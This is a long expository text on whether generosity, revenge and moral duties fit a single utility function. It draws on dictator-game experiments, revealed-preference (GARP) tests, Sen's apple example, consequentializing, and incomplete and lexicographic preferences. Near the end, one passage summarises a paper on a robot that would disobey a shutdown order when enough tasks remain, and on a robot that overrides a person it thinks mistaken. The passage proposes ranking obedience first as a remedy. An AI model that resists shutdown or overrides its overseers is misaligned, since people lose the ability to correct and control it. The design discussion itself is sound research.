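Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, asked whether people who share money want the other person to have it. They used the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum with an anonymous stranger, who must accept the split. Forty students each decided how to split $10. Before the strangers had heard about the game, the researchers unexpectedly offered each student $9 to leave. If the student accepted, the stranger would get nothing and never learn that there had been money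 to share.

A student who cares only about how much each person gets should not accept $9 to leave. A selfish student could keep $10 by staying, and a generous one could keep $9 and give the stranger $1. But 11 of the 40 students took the $9, including two who had planned to keep all $10.

These students might have wanted to escape responsibility for the stranger or be rid of the choice, or they might have assumed that the researchers expected them to take the offer. A second study tested these explanations with a private version of the game. The stranger would never learn about the choice even if the student stayed, because any gift would arrive as an extra payment with a note of thanks for taking part in an earlier task.

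| Version of the game | Average planned gift | Took $9 and left |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, stranger would learn of the choice | $2.40 | 11 of 40 |
| Study 2, stranger would learn of the choice | $2.67 | 9 of 21 |
| Study 2, private | $1.79 | 1 of 24 |

All three explanations apply equally to the private game, yet almost nobody paid to leave it. The groups were small, but chance doesn't easily explain such a large difference. Dana and colleagues conclude that many people give because they don't want to fall short of what the other person expects.

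They adapt a formula from the economists Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg. If a student gives g and thinks the stranger expects e, her utility is

10 − g − a × |e − g|

where a measures how much she minds missing the expectation. Suppose she thinks the stranger expects $5. If a is 2, she gives $5 and has a utility of 5. If a is 0.5, she keeps everything and has a utility of 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. In both cases she does better by leaving, because the stranger then expects nothing and her utility is 9. If a is only 0.1, staying and keeping the money gives her 9.5, so she doesn't pay to leave. The formula therefore explains why some generous students and some selfish ones left.

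Across the two versions in which the stranger would learn of the choice, 17 of the 43 students who had planned to give something took the $9 instead. The other 26 stayed and gave, although by this formula most of them should have left. In the private game, 13 of 24 gave money to someone who would never know that the giver had a choice. They may have wanted the stranger to have the money or thought they ought to share it, but the experiment doesn't show which.

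Other people avoid the knowledge that would oblige them to act. In an older experiment by Samuel Gaertner, a caller whose accent suggested he was Black told white Americans he had dialled a wrong number with his last dime and needed someone to ring a tow truck. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help if they heard the request, but also more likely to hang up before he could make it. Zachary Grossman and a co-author found that some people will pay to avoid learning how their choices affect others, and attributed this to a wish to protect their self-image.

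Someone who avoids a request may still have a sense of duty. People who take promises seriously may be slow to make them, and a student might think she owes the stranger a share only once he knows about the money. But someone who believed she ought to share any windfall would not give up a dollar to avoid sharing it.

### Which duties fit a utility function over outcomes

A utility function that depends only on outcomes, meaning who ends up with what and how well off they are, can represent both sympathy and a committed person who wants a result for its own sake. If the promise-keeper simply wants her friend to have help, her utility function can give that help more weight than her day at the seaside. She will then be just as satisfied if a neighbour does the lifting instead.

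An outcome can also include how many promises are kept, as long as it doesn't matter who keeps them. A utility function that only counts kept promises predicts that the promise-keeper will break her own promise if that leads two other people to keep theirs. But she will refuse if she thinks that keeping her word is her own responsibility.

Such a function also can't represent the students who paid to leave unnoticed unless outcomes include what other people know and expect. It can't represent Chen and Schonger's donors unless it includes the act of deciding, or how the donors see themselves afterwards. A function that gives each apple a fixed value leaves out rules that depend on what else is available, such as the courtesy of not taking the last apple from a bowl. A duty that no gain could outweigh is also difficult to represent, because if the function gives it any finite weight, a large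 enough gain would outweigh it.

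## Testing whether sacrifices fit one preference ordering

Many utility functions can fit a single act of generosity. To test whether a person's sacrifices follow one preference ordering, an observer has to see her make several at different prices. Economists do this by varying the cost of giving from one decision to the next.

### A contradiction in two choices

Suppose a student divides money between herself and a stranger. In her first decision, the amounts must satisfy own + 2 × other = 60, so each pound for the stranger costs her £2. She keeps £10 and gives him £25. In her second decision, the amounts must satisfy 2 × own + other = 60, so each pound for him costs her 50p. This time she keeps £25 and gives him £10.

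| Rule | Her choice | What her other choice would have used up |
|---|---|---|
| own + 2 × other = 60 | (10, 25) | 25 + 20 = 45 |
| 2 × own + other = 60 | (25, 10) | 20 + 25 = 45 |

Under each rule, she could have had the pair she chose under the other rule, with 15 left over. Under the first rule, she chose (10, 25) over (30, 15), which gives both people more than (25, 10). If more money for either person is better, she must therefore prefer (10, 25) to (25, 10). But under the second rule, she chose (25, 10) over (15, 30), which gives both people more than (10, 25). That implies the opposite preference, so no utility function that rises with both amounts can fit her two choices.

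The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, extends this check to any number of choices. It needs two definitions:

- **Directly revealed preferred:** a person chose A when she could have afforded B.
- **Indirectly revealed preferred:** a chain of direct comparisons leads from A to B, such as A over C and C over B.

GARP requires that if A is revealed preferred to B, directly or indirectly, a person never chooses B when A is cheaper. The indirect comparisons are needed to detect cycles like the stamp collector's, in which no two choices contradict each other.

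Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some well-behaved utility function fits a finite set of choices from straight-line budgets if and only if the choices satisfy GARP. "Well-behaved" means that more is better, that small changes in the amounts never make the utility jump, and that the function is concave, which implies that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. Without the requirement that more is better, any choices would pass the test, because a function that gave every option the same number would fit them.

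Now suppose the student had given more when giving was cheaper, picking (40, 10) under the first rule and (10, 40) under the second. Each choice would have used up 90 under the other rule, so neither was affordable when she made the other, and her choices satisfy GARP. The function √own + √other fits them, since no other affordable division scores higher in either decision.

But a function that gives each division the smaller of own + 2 × other and 2 × own + other also fits. The two functions rank (60, 0) and (19, 19) differently. The sum of square roots is higher for (19, 19), at about 8.7 compared with 7.7, while the other function is higher for (60, 0), at 60 compared with 57. Passing GARP therefore shows that at least one utility function fits a person's choices, but an observer needs more choices to narrow down which.

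Researchers also measure how far someone's choices are from passing the test. They shrink every budget by the same proportion until the contradictions disappear, and the remaining fraction is the person's score. The inconsistent student scores 45/60, or 0.75, as if she had wasted a quarter of her money. A score of 1 means the choices contain no contradictions, or only ones that a tiny cut in the budgets would remove. Many researchers treat 0.95 as close enough, though that cutoff has no theoretical basis.

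### Giving at different prices

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) gave such decisions to 176 economics students. In a typical one, a student divided 60 tokens, each worth one point if she kept it and two if she passed it to an anonymous classmate. Each point was worth 10 cents. Most students made eight decisions, while the 34 in a fifth session made eleven. The researchers carried out one randomly chosen decision for each student.

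Over 98 percent of the students made choices that a well-behaved utility function could fit or nearly fit. Eighteen students violated GARP, but a tiny change in their choices would have removed every violation for 14 of them. Of the other four, one had a consistency score of 0.98 and three scored below 0.95.

To judge how demanding the test was, Andreoni and Miller simulated people who chose at random. Of these random choosers, 78 percent violated GARP in the eight-decision version and about 95 percent did in the eleven-decision version. The rest passed by luck. The 40 students who always kept everything also raised the pass rate, because someone who does that can't violate GARP. Of the other 136 students, who gave something away, 118 chose consistently, with no violations at all.

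Andreoni and Miller found that three simple utility functions exactly described the choices of 43 percent of the students. They then assigned each remaining student to the closest of the three.

| Utility function | Points from the 60 tokens (own, other) | Exact fit | Exact or closest fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 60, 0 | 23% | 47% |
| The smaller of the two payoffs | 40, 40 | 14% | 30% |
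| Sum of the two payoffs | 0, 120 | 6% | 22% |

When each point they gave up earned a classmate more points, the students who maximised the total gave more tokens, while those who equalised payoffs gave fewer. A single function for everyone might predict the average gift well but describe the choices of almost none of the individual students.

In the fifth session, the researchers also tested whether students would pay to make someone else worse off. They fixed how many points each person would get and let the student choose what a point was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. If she had 10 points and her classmate had 130, a value of 10 cents would give her $1 and him $13. If she chose 6 cents instead, she would get 60 cents and he would get $7.80.

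Eight of the 34 students cut both payoffs at least once, usually when the classmate stood to get much more than they did. The classmate had not wronged them, as the cheat had wronged the avenger, so they seem to have acted from jealousy. Their choices were also less orderly than the gifts. The paper's introduction says all eight had convex preferences, meaning that they liked mixtures at least as much as extremes. But the detailed analysis found that convex preferences could explain only four of the eight, once it allowed for dislike of a classmate's gain. The other four contradicted choices they had made when dividing tokens. Eight people are too few to show how often spite follows an ordering, but these results give less reason for confidence than the headline figure does.

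*Individual Preferences for Giving* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2005) made the test much harder to pass. Each of the 76 Berkeley students in the study made 50 decisions by clicking on a graph of the possible divisions. The researchers also simulated 25,000 random choosers, all of which violated GARP.

Sixty-eight of the students also had violations, and the eight who passed had always kept all the money, so nobody who gave money away was consistent by the strict standard. But 12 of the 20 students who were selfish throughout also had violations, presumably from slips of the mouse. The scores are more informative. Seventy-one percent of the students scored above 0.90, and 54 percent above 0.95, whereas random choosers averaged 0.60 and almost never reached 0.90.

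Fisman and colleagues also simulated random choosers who faced only eight of these budgets, and their average score was 0.91. High scores in a short experiment are therefore weak evidence of consistency. The 50-decision results are better evidence that most people's giving comes close to following one ordering.

People aren't obviously more consistent in ordinary shopping. Andreoni and Miller mention a study by Reinhard Sippel in which 95 percent of participants violated GARP when they chose among eight goods, such as Coca-Cola and video games. The comparison is rough because mistakes are easier to make with more goods, but it gives no reason to think people become unusually erratic when they give up something for others.

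### When the act of giving matters

In both experiments, the researchers asked whether one ordering of final payoffs could explain the choices. Someone who cares only about final payoffs shouldn't mind who transfers the money. Suppose she has $10, another person has nothing, and she gives him $5. If the experimenter first moves $1 from her to him, she should give only $4, because that leaves them both with $5 as before.

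People usually cut their gifts by less than that. In an experiment by Gary Bolton and Elena Katok, participants started with either $18 and a recipient who had $2, or $15 and a recipient who had $5. The average gift was $3.48 with the first split and $2.62 with the second, so it fell by only 86 cents when $3 was moved from the participant to the recipient. One explanation is impure altruism, in which people value the act of giving as well as its result.

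*Impure Altruism in Dictators' Giving* (Korenok, Millner and Razzolini, 2011) tested whether a consistent ordering could include that act. Its 119 participants each made 18 decisions, and in 12 of these the recipient started with some money. Andreoni and Miller's experiment could not detect this kind of inconsistency because its recipients always started with nothing.

Each decision now has three features: what the giver keeps, what the recipient ends up with, and how many tokens the giver passes. The usual GARP test doesn't apply directly, because the number of tokens passed determines all three. Korenok and colleagues instead looked for contradictions like the one in this example:

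| | Giver's points | Recipient's points | Tokens passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1: chosen | 37 | 9 | 3 |
| Decision 1: turned down | 31 | 27 | 9 |
| Decision 2: chosen | 27 | 19 | 8 |
| Decision 2: turned down | 39 | 15 | 4 |

The option this giver turned down in decision 1 is higher on all three counts than the one she chose in decision 2. If more of each is better, she must prefer her first choice to her second. But the option she turned down in decision 2 is higher on all three counts than her first choice, so she must also prefer her second choice to her first. Adding a taste for giving cannot remove this contradiction.

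A utility function over the two final payoffs fit the choices of 40 percent of the givers. Adding the number of tokens passed raised the share to 66 percent. An extra feature always makes a function easier to fit, but about 95 percent of simulated random choosers still failed the looser test, so luck cannot explain the rise. Most givers who failed it came close, and only 15 of the 119 scored below 0.95.

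As a further check, Korenok and colleagues used utility functions estimated from their own participants to predict Bolton and Katok's results. They predicted that moving $3 would reduce the average gift by $1.17, which is much closer to the actual drop of 86 cents than to the $3 that pure altruism implies.

Their result fits Chen and Schonger's finding that people give more when a decision probably won't take effect, since both suggest that people care about what they do as well as what happens. The extra term could again stand for duty, self-image, or the pleasure of giving.

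### Weighing civilians against soldiers

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) applied GARP to moral dilemmas in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*. They asked 1,745 American adults to imagine that one country is certain to win a war and can end it sooner by bombing the other country's civilians. In one example, 6 million soldiers will die if the country doesn't bomb, and almost none will die if it kills 4 million civilians. It can also kill fewer civilians, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians killed.

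Participants judged 21 scenarios with different numbers of lives at stake. They did this once for a war in which the civilians had opposed the fighting and the soldiers were conscripts, and again for a war in which either the civilians had supported the fighting or the soldiers had volunteered.

A utility function over lives can represent consistent answers, much as a function over payoffs represents consistent gifts. The function that Guzmán and colleagues fitted to the average answers is approximately

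√(w × civilians spared) + √((1 − w) × soldiers saved)

where w is the weight on civilians, and 0.5 means that civilians and soldiers count equally. The last column of the table applies the fitted weights to the example with 4 million civilians.

| Version of the war | People with no GARP violations | Weight on civilians | Civilians spared in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported it | 77% | 0.49 | 1.6 million |
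| Neither group was willing | 71% | 0.61 | 2.0 million |
| Soldiers volunteered | 78% | 0.80 | 2.9 million |

Simulated people who answered at random had a median of 61 violations. Guzmán and colleagues also simulated people who responded to the number of soldiers saved per civilian death as participants did on average, but made each judgement independently. They still had a median of 45. So most participants were highly consistent within each version, although they gave civilians' lives very different weights in different versions.

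Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind builds a "rightness function" for the occasion, uses it to find the best available option, and then discards it, rather than consulting one permanent moral ranking. As evidence, they note that 78 percent of participants changed at least some judgements between versions, and that about half of those participants had no violations in either version.

However, the versions differed in their facts as well as their wording. Many people think it is worse to kill those who never agreed to take part in a war. Someone with a fixed ranking that accounted for consent would also shift her weights between versions while remaining consistent within each. The data fit this explanation as well as they fit the idea that people construct a new function for each version.

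The study was also meant to refute a theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene, who attributes moral dilemmas to a conflict between an emotional reaction against killing bystanders and reasoning about how to save the most lives. He had suggested that people can't weigh the emotional reaction against saving lives, which would mean they choose one extreme or the other. But 71 percent of participants chose a compromise at least once, and in each version about 60 percent of those who compromised had no GARP violations.

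Greene objected in a letter, *The dual-process theory of moral judgment...* (2023), that his theory leaves room for compromises and that the two processes can respond to how many lives are at stake. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues answered in *Reply to Greene* (2023) that the theory has to explain why people's compromises are consistent with one another, not just why people compromise. They argued that it describes no mechanism that would produce this consistency.

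The reply works against a theory in which the alarm is absolute, or in which the two processes interrupt each other unpredictably. It works less well if the emotion grows with the number of civilians killed and people weigh it against the number of soldiers saved, because they would then behave as if they were maximising a weighted function. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene writes that his theory needs revision, though he still thinks that studies of brain damage support two distinct processes.

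Consistent choices don't show that someone is weighing lives. The fixed rule "always spare half the civilians and save half the soldiers" satisfies GARP, apart from rounding, although Guzmán and colleagues write that no inflexible rule can produce compromises that do. It satisfies GARP because it leads to the same choices as maximising civilians spared × soldiers saved. On average, people in the study saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more soldiers, so not all participants were following this rule.

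These were also judgements about other people's deaths in an imaginary war. Participants earned $1 whatever they answered, and the researchers asked them what felt morally right, not what they would do. The results suggest that people can rank moral trade-offs consistently, but not that they follow that ranking when they make sacrifices themselves.

### When taking becomes possible

The students made all their choices in one sitting, under one set of rules, which limits what GARP can show. The smoker might pass one test on Sunday and another on Tuesday, but fail if both days' choices were tested together.

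Small changes in a giving task can have a similar effect. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) collected decisions from nearly 200 people and varied what they could do. In one version, a participant had $10, another person had $5, and the participant could give him any amount of her own money. In another, she could also take up to $5 from him.

If she has a concave utility function over final payoffs, being able to take his money should change her choice only if she would otherwise have given nothing. Suppose she gives $2 when she can only give, which leaves her with $8 and him with $7. If she preferred taking his $5 to giving $2, her concave utility function would mean she also preferred the options in between, such as giving $1, to giving $2. But she could have given $1 in the first version and chose not to, so she should still give $2 when she can take.

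Yet *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* reports that far fewer people gave anything when they could also take. According to Korenok and colleagues, the other person ended up with an average of $6.33 when participants couldn't take anything and $2.52 when they could take up to $5. Even then, some participants didn't choose the most selfish option, so pure selfishness doesn't explain everyone's choices.

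Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, also found that the option to take could reverse people's generosity. He concludes that gifts in these games don't reveal a concern for others independent of the situation, and may be an artefact of experiments. When a researcher hands participants money and offers only ways to give it away, they may infer that they are supposed to give. If they can also take the other person's money, just keeping their own may already seem decent.

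Korenok and colleagues offer a less sceptical explanation. They treat the version that allows taking as if the participant started with all $15, so leaving the other person's $5 alone counts as giving him $5. People who value the act of giving then feel they have already given a lot. From their own participants' utility functions, the researchers predicted that the recipient's average payoff would fall from $6.43 to $3.58, which accounts for most of the drop that List observed. But the explanation works only if not taking someone's money feels the same as giving him money, and many people would see a moral difference.

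Privacy also affects how much people give. Andreoni and Miller's students gave away 23 percent of the money when each token was worth the same to both people. The paper mentions two experiments with stricter anonymity, in which participants gave only 9 and 15 percent. Andreoni and Miller assumed that preferences are well-behaved within a given environment, without claiming that one ordering of payoffs would hold everywhere. They left it to later research to find out whether preferences shift systematically when the environment changes.

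### The same people in different games

Most of these comparisons use different people in each situation, so they can't show how stable any one person's preferences are. Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann (2011) had the same people play four games of sharing, bargaining and cooperation. They estimated how much each person disliked having less than others and how much they disliked having more, then used these estimates to predict behaviour across the games. The predictions worked reasonably well for the group as a whole but less well for individuals.

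Andreoni and Miller's own predictions have the same limitation. From their students' gifts, they predicted that 6 to 22 percent of choices would be cooperative in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. The actual figure in an earlier experiment was 20 percent. This supports their estimate of how common each type of preference is, but the two experiments had different participants, so it doesn't show that the students who gave money would also have cooperated.

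There is less evidence about revenge. Christopher Anderson and Louis Putterman (2006) and Jeffrey Carpenter (2007) varied the price of punishing people who contributed too little to a group. People bought less punishment when it cost more, as they do with most goods, so they weigh punishment against other things they want. But a falling demand curve is weaker evidence of a single preference ordering than passing GARP, because average punishment can fall smoothly as the price rises even if many individuals make inconsistent choices.

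Castillo, Cross and Freer studied individuals in a bargaining experiment in which people could reject offers. Someone who rejects an offer gives up money to deny money to the person who made it, much as the avenger does. Sixty-three percent of the people who received offers violated convexity, which requires liking mixtures of options. Those who satisfied it had accepted every offer, so they never punished anyone. The people who rejected offers might still have had consistent orderings of a less standard kind, because a person can rank options consistently without liking mixtures.

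Within a single task, most people's gifts come close to fitting one ordering, especially if the ordering also covers the act of giving. Evidence that the same ordering carries over to other tasks is much weaker, and for revenge even consistency within a task is doubtful. An observer who had watched a student make 50 gifts could probably predict her next one at a new price, but might be badly wrong about whether she would take a stranger's $5. He could still describe her with a single utility function by treating "giving nothing" as a different option when she can also take, but he would then need to know which other details of a situation to include when defining her options.

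## When one utility function fits only by redescribing the options

Amartya Sen used the example of a polite dinner guest to show why such details matter. She takes an apple when the fruit basket holds two, but takes nothing when it holds only one, because taking the last apple would be rude.

| Menu | Her choice |
|---|---|
| Nothing, apple 1, apple 2 | Apple 1 |
| Nothing, apple 1 | Nothing |

The guest's choices violate a condition that economists call condition α, or contraction consistency. If a person picks an option from a menu, she should also pick it from any shorter menu that still contains it. The guest takes apple 1 when apple 2 is also there, but takes nothing when apple 1 is the only apple. No utility function over these three options fits both choices, because apple 1 would need a higher utility than taking nothing in the first case and a lower one in the second.

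Her behaviour isn't odd, though. Sen (1993) concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that an observer can't tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something beyond the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

Describing the options more fully removes the contradiction. If "taking an apple and leaving another" has a utility of 2, "taking nothing" 1, and "taking the last apple" 0, the guest maximises the same function both times.

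This description may also need to include who made the choice. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argued that people can care about how a choice comes about, including who makes it. The guest might happily eat the last apple if her host put it on her plate.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, keep the original three options and treat politeness as a constraint. The guest always prefers an apple to nothing, but a norm forbids her to take the last one. They require only that she pick the best option the norm permits, which she does.

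Menus can also change what people believe. In another of Sen's examples, a person accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but would stay at home if he offered her a choice of tea or cocaine. Suppose tea in a drug-free house is worth 3 to her, staying at home 2, and tea in a house where people take cocaine 1. If she is 90 percent sure that the house is drug-free, going to tea is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so she goes. Once he offers cocaine, she knows that the house isn't drug-free, so tea there is worth 1 and she stays at home. The offer changes her beliefs but not her utility function.

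### A utility function for any behaviour

If an observer may add any detail he likes, he can find a utility function for anyone. Let s be a person's whole situation, including the menu, everything that has happened before and her motive, and let a be something she could do. Treat every pair (a, s) as a separate option, and define

u(a, s) = 1 if she does a in situation s, and 0 otherwise.

u assigns 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, so she always maximises it. Choices can contradict each other only if they have options in common, and here no option appears in two situations. The same method fits a utility function to the stamp collector who trades in circles and to someone who decides everything by tossing a coin.

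The observer can't use u to predict anything. If the guest next sees a basket with one apple and one pear, the situation is new, so he has to wait for her choice before he can assign the utilities. If he instead supposes that she dislikes taking the last of anything, he can predict that she will leave the last biscuit, and he may turn out to be wrong.

Treating norms as constraints has the same problem. An observer could suppose that some norm forbids whatever the person didn't choose, and then any behaviour would fit, even if she were indifferent between all the options. Bossert and Suzumura require only that a norm always leaves something to choose, so the observer needs independent evidence of which norms people follow.

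A new description of the options is useful if it rules out some choices. Korenok and colleagues included the number of tokens passed in their description of a gift, and that description was useful because it still ruled out most random choices. In the war dilemma, treating the deaths of willing and unwilling civilians as different outcomes would be useful only if people drew the same distinction in other wars.

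### Which differences count?

In John Broome's example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to choose home over the mountains.

Maurice's preferences go round in a circle, like the stamp collector's. He can defend them by distinguishing two ways of staying at home:

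1. Staying at home after turning down Rome
2. Visiting Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Staying at home after turning down the mountains

This ranking is transitive and fits all three preferences. As Filipović notes in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, people redescribe options in this way to defend even the most basic requirements of rationality against counterexamples, but Broome warned that doing so can make the requirements vacuous. Transitivity, for example, would rule out none of Maurice's preferences if he could always split an option in two.

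Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under this rule, Maurice may split "staying at home" into different outcomes if avoiding cowardice is a good reason for a preference. The stamp collector would have to explain why it should matter which stamp she last turned down before she could split "having stamp A" on that basis.

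The objection to Broome's rule is that someone has to judge which reasons are good. Many economists wanted to avoid this by requiring only that a person's preferences be coherent. Broome accepted that his rule involves such judgements, and used this to argue against the view, associated with Hume, that reason can require preferences to be coherent but can't condemn any single preference.

*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends a moderate version of Hume's view. It argues that decision theory can't settle whether the description of a problem is legitimate, because the theory assumes that the description already includes everything that matters to the person. This suggests splitting an option into two whenever the person cares about the difference between them, whether or not her reason is good.

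The two rules give different results for a superstitious guest who refuses the thirteenth apple. Under Broome's rule, being thirteenth doesn't make an apple a different option, so she is irrational if she takes other apples but refuses this one. An observer who wants to predict her behaviour should still treat the thirteenth apple as a separate option.

An observer can't learn what someone cares about from the same choices the observer is trying to explain, but can ask them or look at their other choices. If Maurice really cares about avoiding cowardice, he should also be reluctant to turn down a parachute jump and stay at home, but have no trouble turning down a museum visit.

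### Duties as values

Moral philosophers do something similar, called consequentialising, when they represent duties as values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* entry gives the example of Abe, who could break a promise to prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Many people think Abe should keep his promise, but as with the promise-keeper, a function that counts only how many promises are kept would rank breaking it higher.

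The solution is to rank outcomes from Abe's point of view, because he has a special responsibility for his own actions. Suppose he counts breaking his own promise as −10 and anyone else breaking theirs as −1. Keeping his promise then scores −2 and breaking it scores −10, so he keeps it. This value is "agent-relative", because Bert should give the extra weight to his own promise rather than Abe's. The same approach can represent what Sen called commitment, as long as Abe's score isn't treated as a measure of his well-being.

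A general method is to rank every act a moral theory permits above every alternative it forbids. This resembles giving a score of 1 to whatever the guest does, but it starts from moral verdicts and works only if those verdicts have the right structure.

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, worked out what that structure is. He asked when a moral theory amounts to maximising exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, the same for everyone, and proved that it does if and only if it meets three conditions:

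- **Agent neutrality:** people who face the same alternatives have the same permissible ones.
- **No dilemmas:** at least one alternative is always permissible.
- **Dominance:** if x is permissible and y is wrong in one situation, y is wrong in every situation where x is available.

Abe's duty violates agent neutrality, since he and Bert should rank the same outcomes differently. Brown concludes from this that there is no single good for everyone to maximise. But Abe could still have his own utility function, which is all that learning one person's values requires.

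Dilemmas are harder to represent with a utility function. Suppose the promise-keeper has promised to help two friends at the same time, and thinks it would be wrong to let either down. A utility function ranks at least one of her options highest, so a rule of choosing the best would permit an option she thinks is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proposal to rank such options in a circle, so that each is worse than another. This can represent the dilemma if there are at least three options, but it gives up transitivity, which a utility function requires.

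Dominance is close to the condition the polite guest breaks. Brown gives the example of a theory that permits any act producing at least 80 percent as much well-being as the best alternative.

| Well-being from each alternative | Permissible |
|---|---|
| 120, 100, 80 | 120, 100 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 100, 80 |

The act that produces 80 is wrong when 120 is available but permissible when 120 isn't, although 100 is available both times. One could let the value of an outcome depend on the alternatives, but Brown replies that many different rankings would then fit these verdicts equally well. Nobody chooses between outcomes from different sets of options, so the verdicts don't determine how those outcomes compare.

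Even when a ranking gives the right verdicts, more than one set of numbers may fit it. Abe keeps his promise whether breaking it counts as −10 or −100. Now suppose he can do someone a favour worth 1, with a 5 percent chance that it will delay him and make him break his promise. The expected loss is 0.5 if a broken promise counts as −10, so he does the favour. If it counts as −100, the expected loss is 5, and he refuses. An observer who had only seen Abe choose between outcomes that were certain couldn't predict whether he would do the favour.

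Some philosophers also object that the ranking gets the explanation backwards. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross thought that breaking a promise is bad because it is wrong, rather than the reverse. The objection matters less to an observer who only wants to predict what Abe will do.

### Options a person can't rank

Other departures from a single utility function give up one of its standard features instead of adding detail to the options. A person may have incomplete preferences, for example. Suppose the woman with a job offer abroad and a father who needs care judges her options by two standards:

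| Option | Career | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Good job abroad | 9 | 3 |
| Lesser job, further away | 8 | 2 |
| Caring for her father | 4 | 8 |

She prefers one option to another only if it scores higher on both standards. She therefore prefers the good job to the lesser one, but can't rank either against caring for her father. This isn't indifference, because if she were indifferent between the lesser job and caring for her father, she would have to prefer the good job to caring for him, and she doesn't.

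Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model how someone like her chooses when she has to choose anyway. She combines her two standards, giving career a weight of w and family a weight of 1 − w, but w varies from one occasion to the next. If w averages 0.6, the good job scores 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6 on average, and the other two options score 5.6 each.

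If x beats y by d₁ on career and d₂ on family, she picks x with a probability of approximately

Φ( (0.6 × d₁ + 0.4 × d₂) / (τ × |d₁ − d₂|) )

where τ is the standard deviation of w, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. Let τ be 0.1. Between the good job and her father, d₁ is 5 and d₂ is −5, so the probability is Φ(1), or 84 percent. The other 16 percent of the time, the weight on career falls below 0.5 and she chooses her father. Between the two jobs, d₁ and d₂ are both 1, so the weight doesn't matter and she always picks the good job.

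A system that assumes she has a single utility function would treat her reversals as mistakes. In the model that Benavoli and colleagues use, a robot never lets a person decide if it is certain about what she wants and thinks she makes mistakes. She would lose control over the decision because someone had made her compare options she couldn't compare.

Companies often train language models on data from people who must say which of two answers is better. Benavoli and colleagues call this procedure "flawed from the start" and recommend letting people say that they can't compare the answers. A system could then learn several utilities for each person, much as some algorithms fit several reward functions to one set of behaviour.

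Their argument is mathematical, so it doesn't show how often people find options incomparable. Reversals alone are weak evidence of incomparability, because people also reverse their choices when they are careless or can barely tell the options apart. But the two explanations make different predictions. The good job beats both alternatives by the same average margin of 1, so a simple model of random mistakes predicts that she will reverse equally often in both comparisons. If she has two standards and a shifting weight, she will reverse only when the standards conflict.

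### Priorities no number can express

A person with an absolute priority won't give up any of one thing for any amount of another. If the promise-keeper puts her word first, she ranks her options by whether she keeps it and considers enjoyment only to break ties. Such rankings are called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second.

A bonus of 1,000 for keeping her word wouldn't capture this, since 167 days at the seaside, worth 6 each, would outweigh it. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes a more drastic approach that represents a ban on lying by giving each of one's own lies infinite disvalue. But an infinite bonus for a kept promise would make a pleasant day of helping and a miserable one equally good, since infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 2.

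A utility function with finite values can fit her choices when nothing is uncertain. Let e be her enjoyment, from 0 upwards, and let her utility be e / (1 + e), plus 1 if she keeps her word. The fraction is always below 1, so no amount of enjoyment makes up for a broken promise.

The trouble comes with risk. Let G be the utility of keeping her word and having a good day, M of keeping it and having a dull day, and B of breaking it, with G > M > B. She can have the dull day for certain, or a plan that leads to the good day but has a probability p of making her break her promise. If she maximises expected utility, she takes the risk whenever

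(1 − p) × G + p × B > M

which is true for any p below (G − M) / (G − B). That number is always above zero, however terrible B is. With G = 3, M = 2 and B = −1,000,000, she accepts a risk of one in two million. Someone whose promise has absolute priority would refuse even that, so no real numbers can represent her.

Few people seem to live this way. The promise-keeper probably drives to her friend's house by a pleasant road without checking whether another road is slightly less likely to make her late. Benavoli and colleagues note that a strict rule against killing would forbid driving altogether, because any trip could cause a fatal accident. People who say nothing could outweigh a duty may mean that no ordinary gain could, or that they refuse to think about the trade.

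It might still be good to build an absolute priority into a machine. Benavoli and colleagues propose one for shutting down when told to. If obeying is worth only a fixed bonus, a robot with enough tasks left to finish will gain more by disobeying. They therefore rank the robot's options first by whether it obeys, and only then by how well it does its tasks. Their proposal concerns what a machine's goals should be, and is not evidence that people's goals have the same structure.

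### Rankings that take turns

A person may also act on different rankings at different times. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner who orders chicken when the menu offers chicken or steak, but steak when it also includes frog's legs. The diner may be using one ranking when frog's legs are on the menu and another when they aren't, or may have a single ranking and take frog's legs as a sign that the cook is good enough to trust with a steak.

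Explaining choices with several rankings can be as uninformative as redescribing the options. Suppose a person has one ranking for each dish on a menu, with that dish at the top, and is said to use whichever ranking puts her chosen dish first. Any order she places will fit. The explanation is informative only if it uses few rankings and specifies in advance when each one applies.

Two utility functions may be enough to describe the smoker's choices, one for when he is calm and one for when he craves a cigarette. If the sight of a lighter reliably triggers the craving, an observer can predict which function he will act on. The observer could also write a single function that gives "smoking while craving" a high number and "smoking while calm" a low one. It would make the same predictions, but anyone who used it to decide what the smoker wants would conclude that he wants to smoke whenever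 he has a craving, even though he prefers not to when calm.

### Can people without one ordering be exploited?

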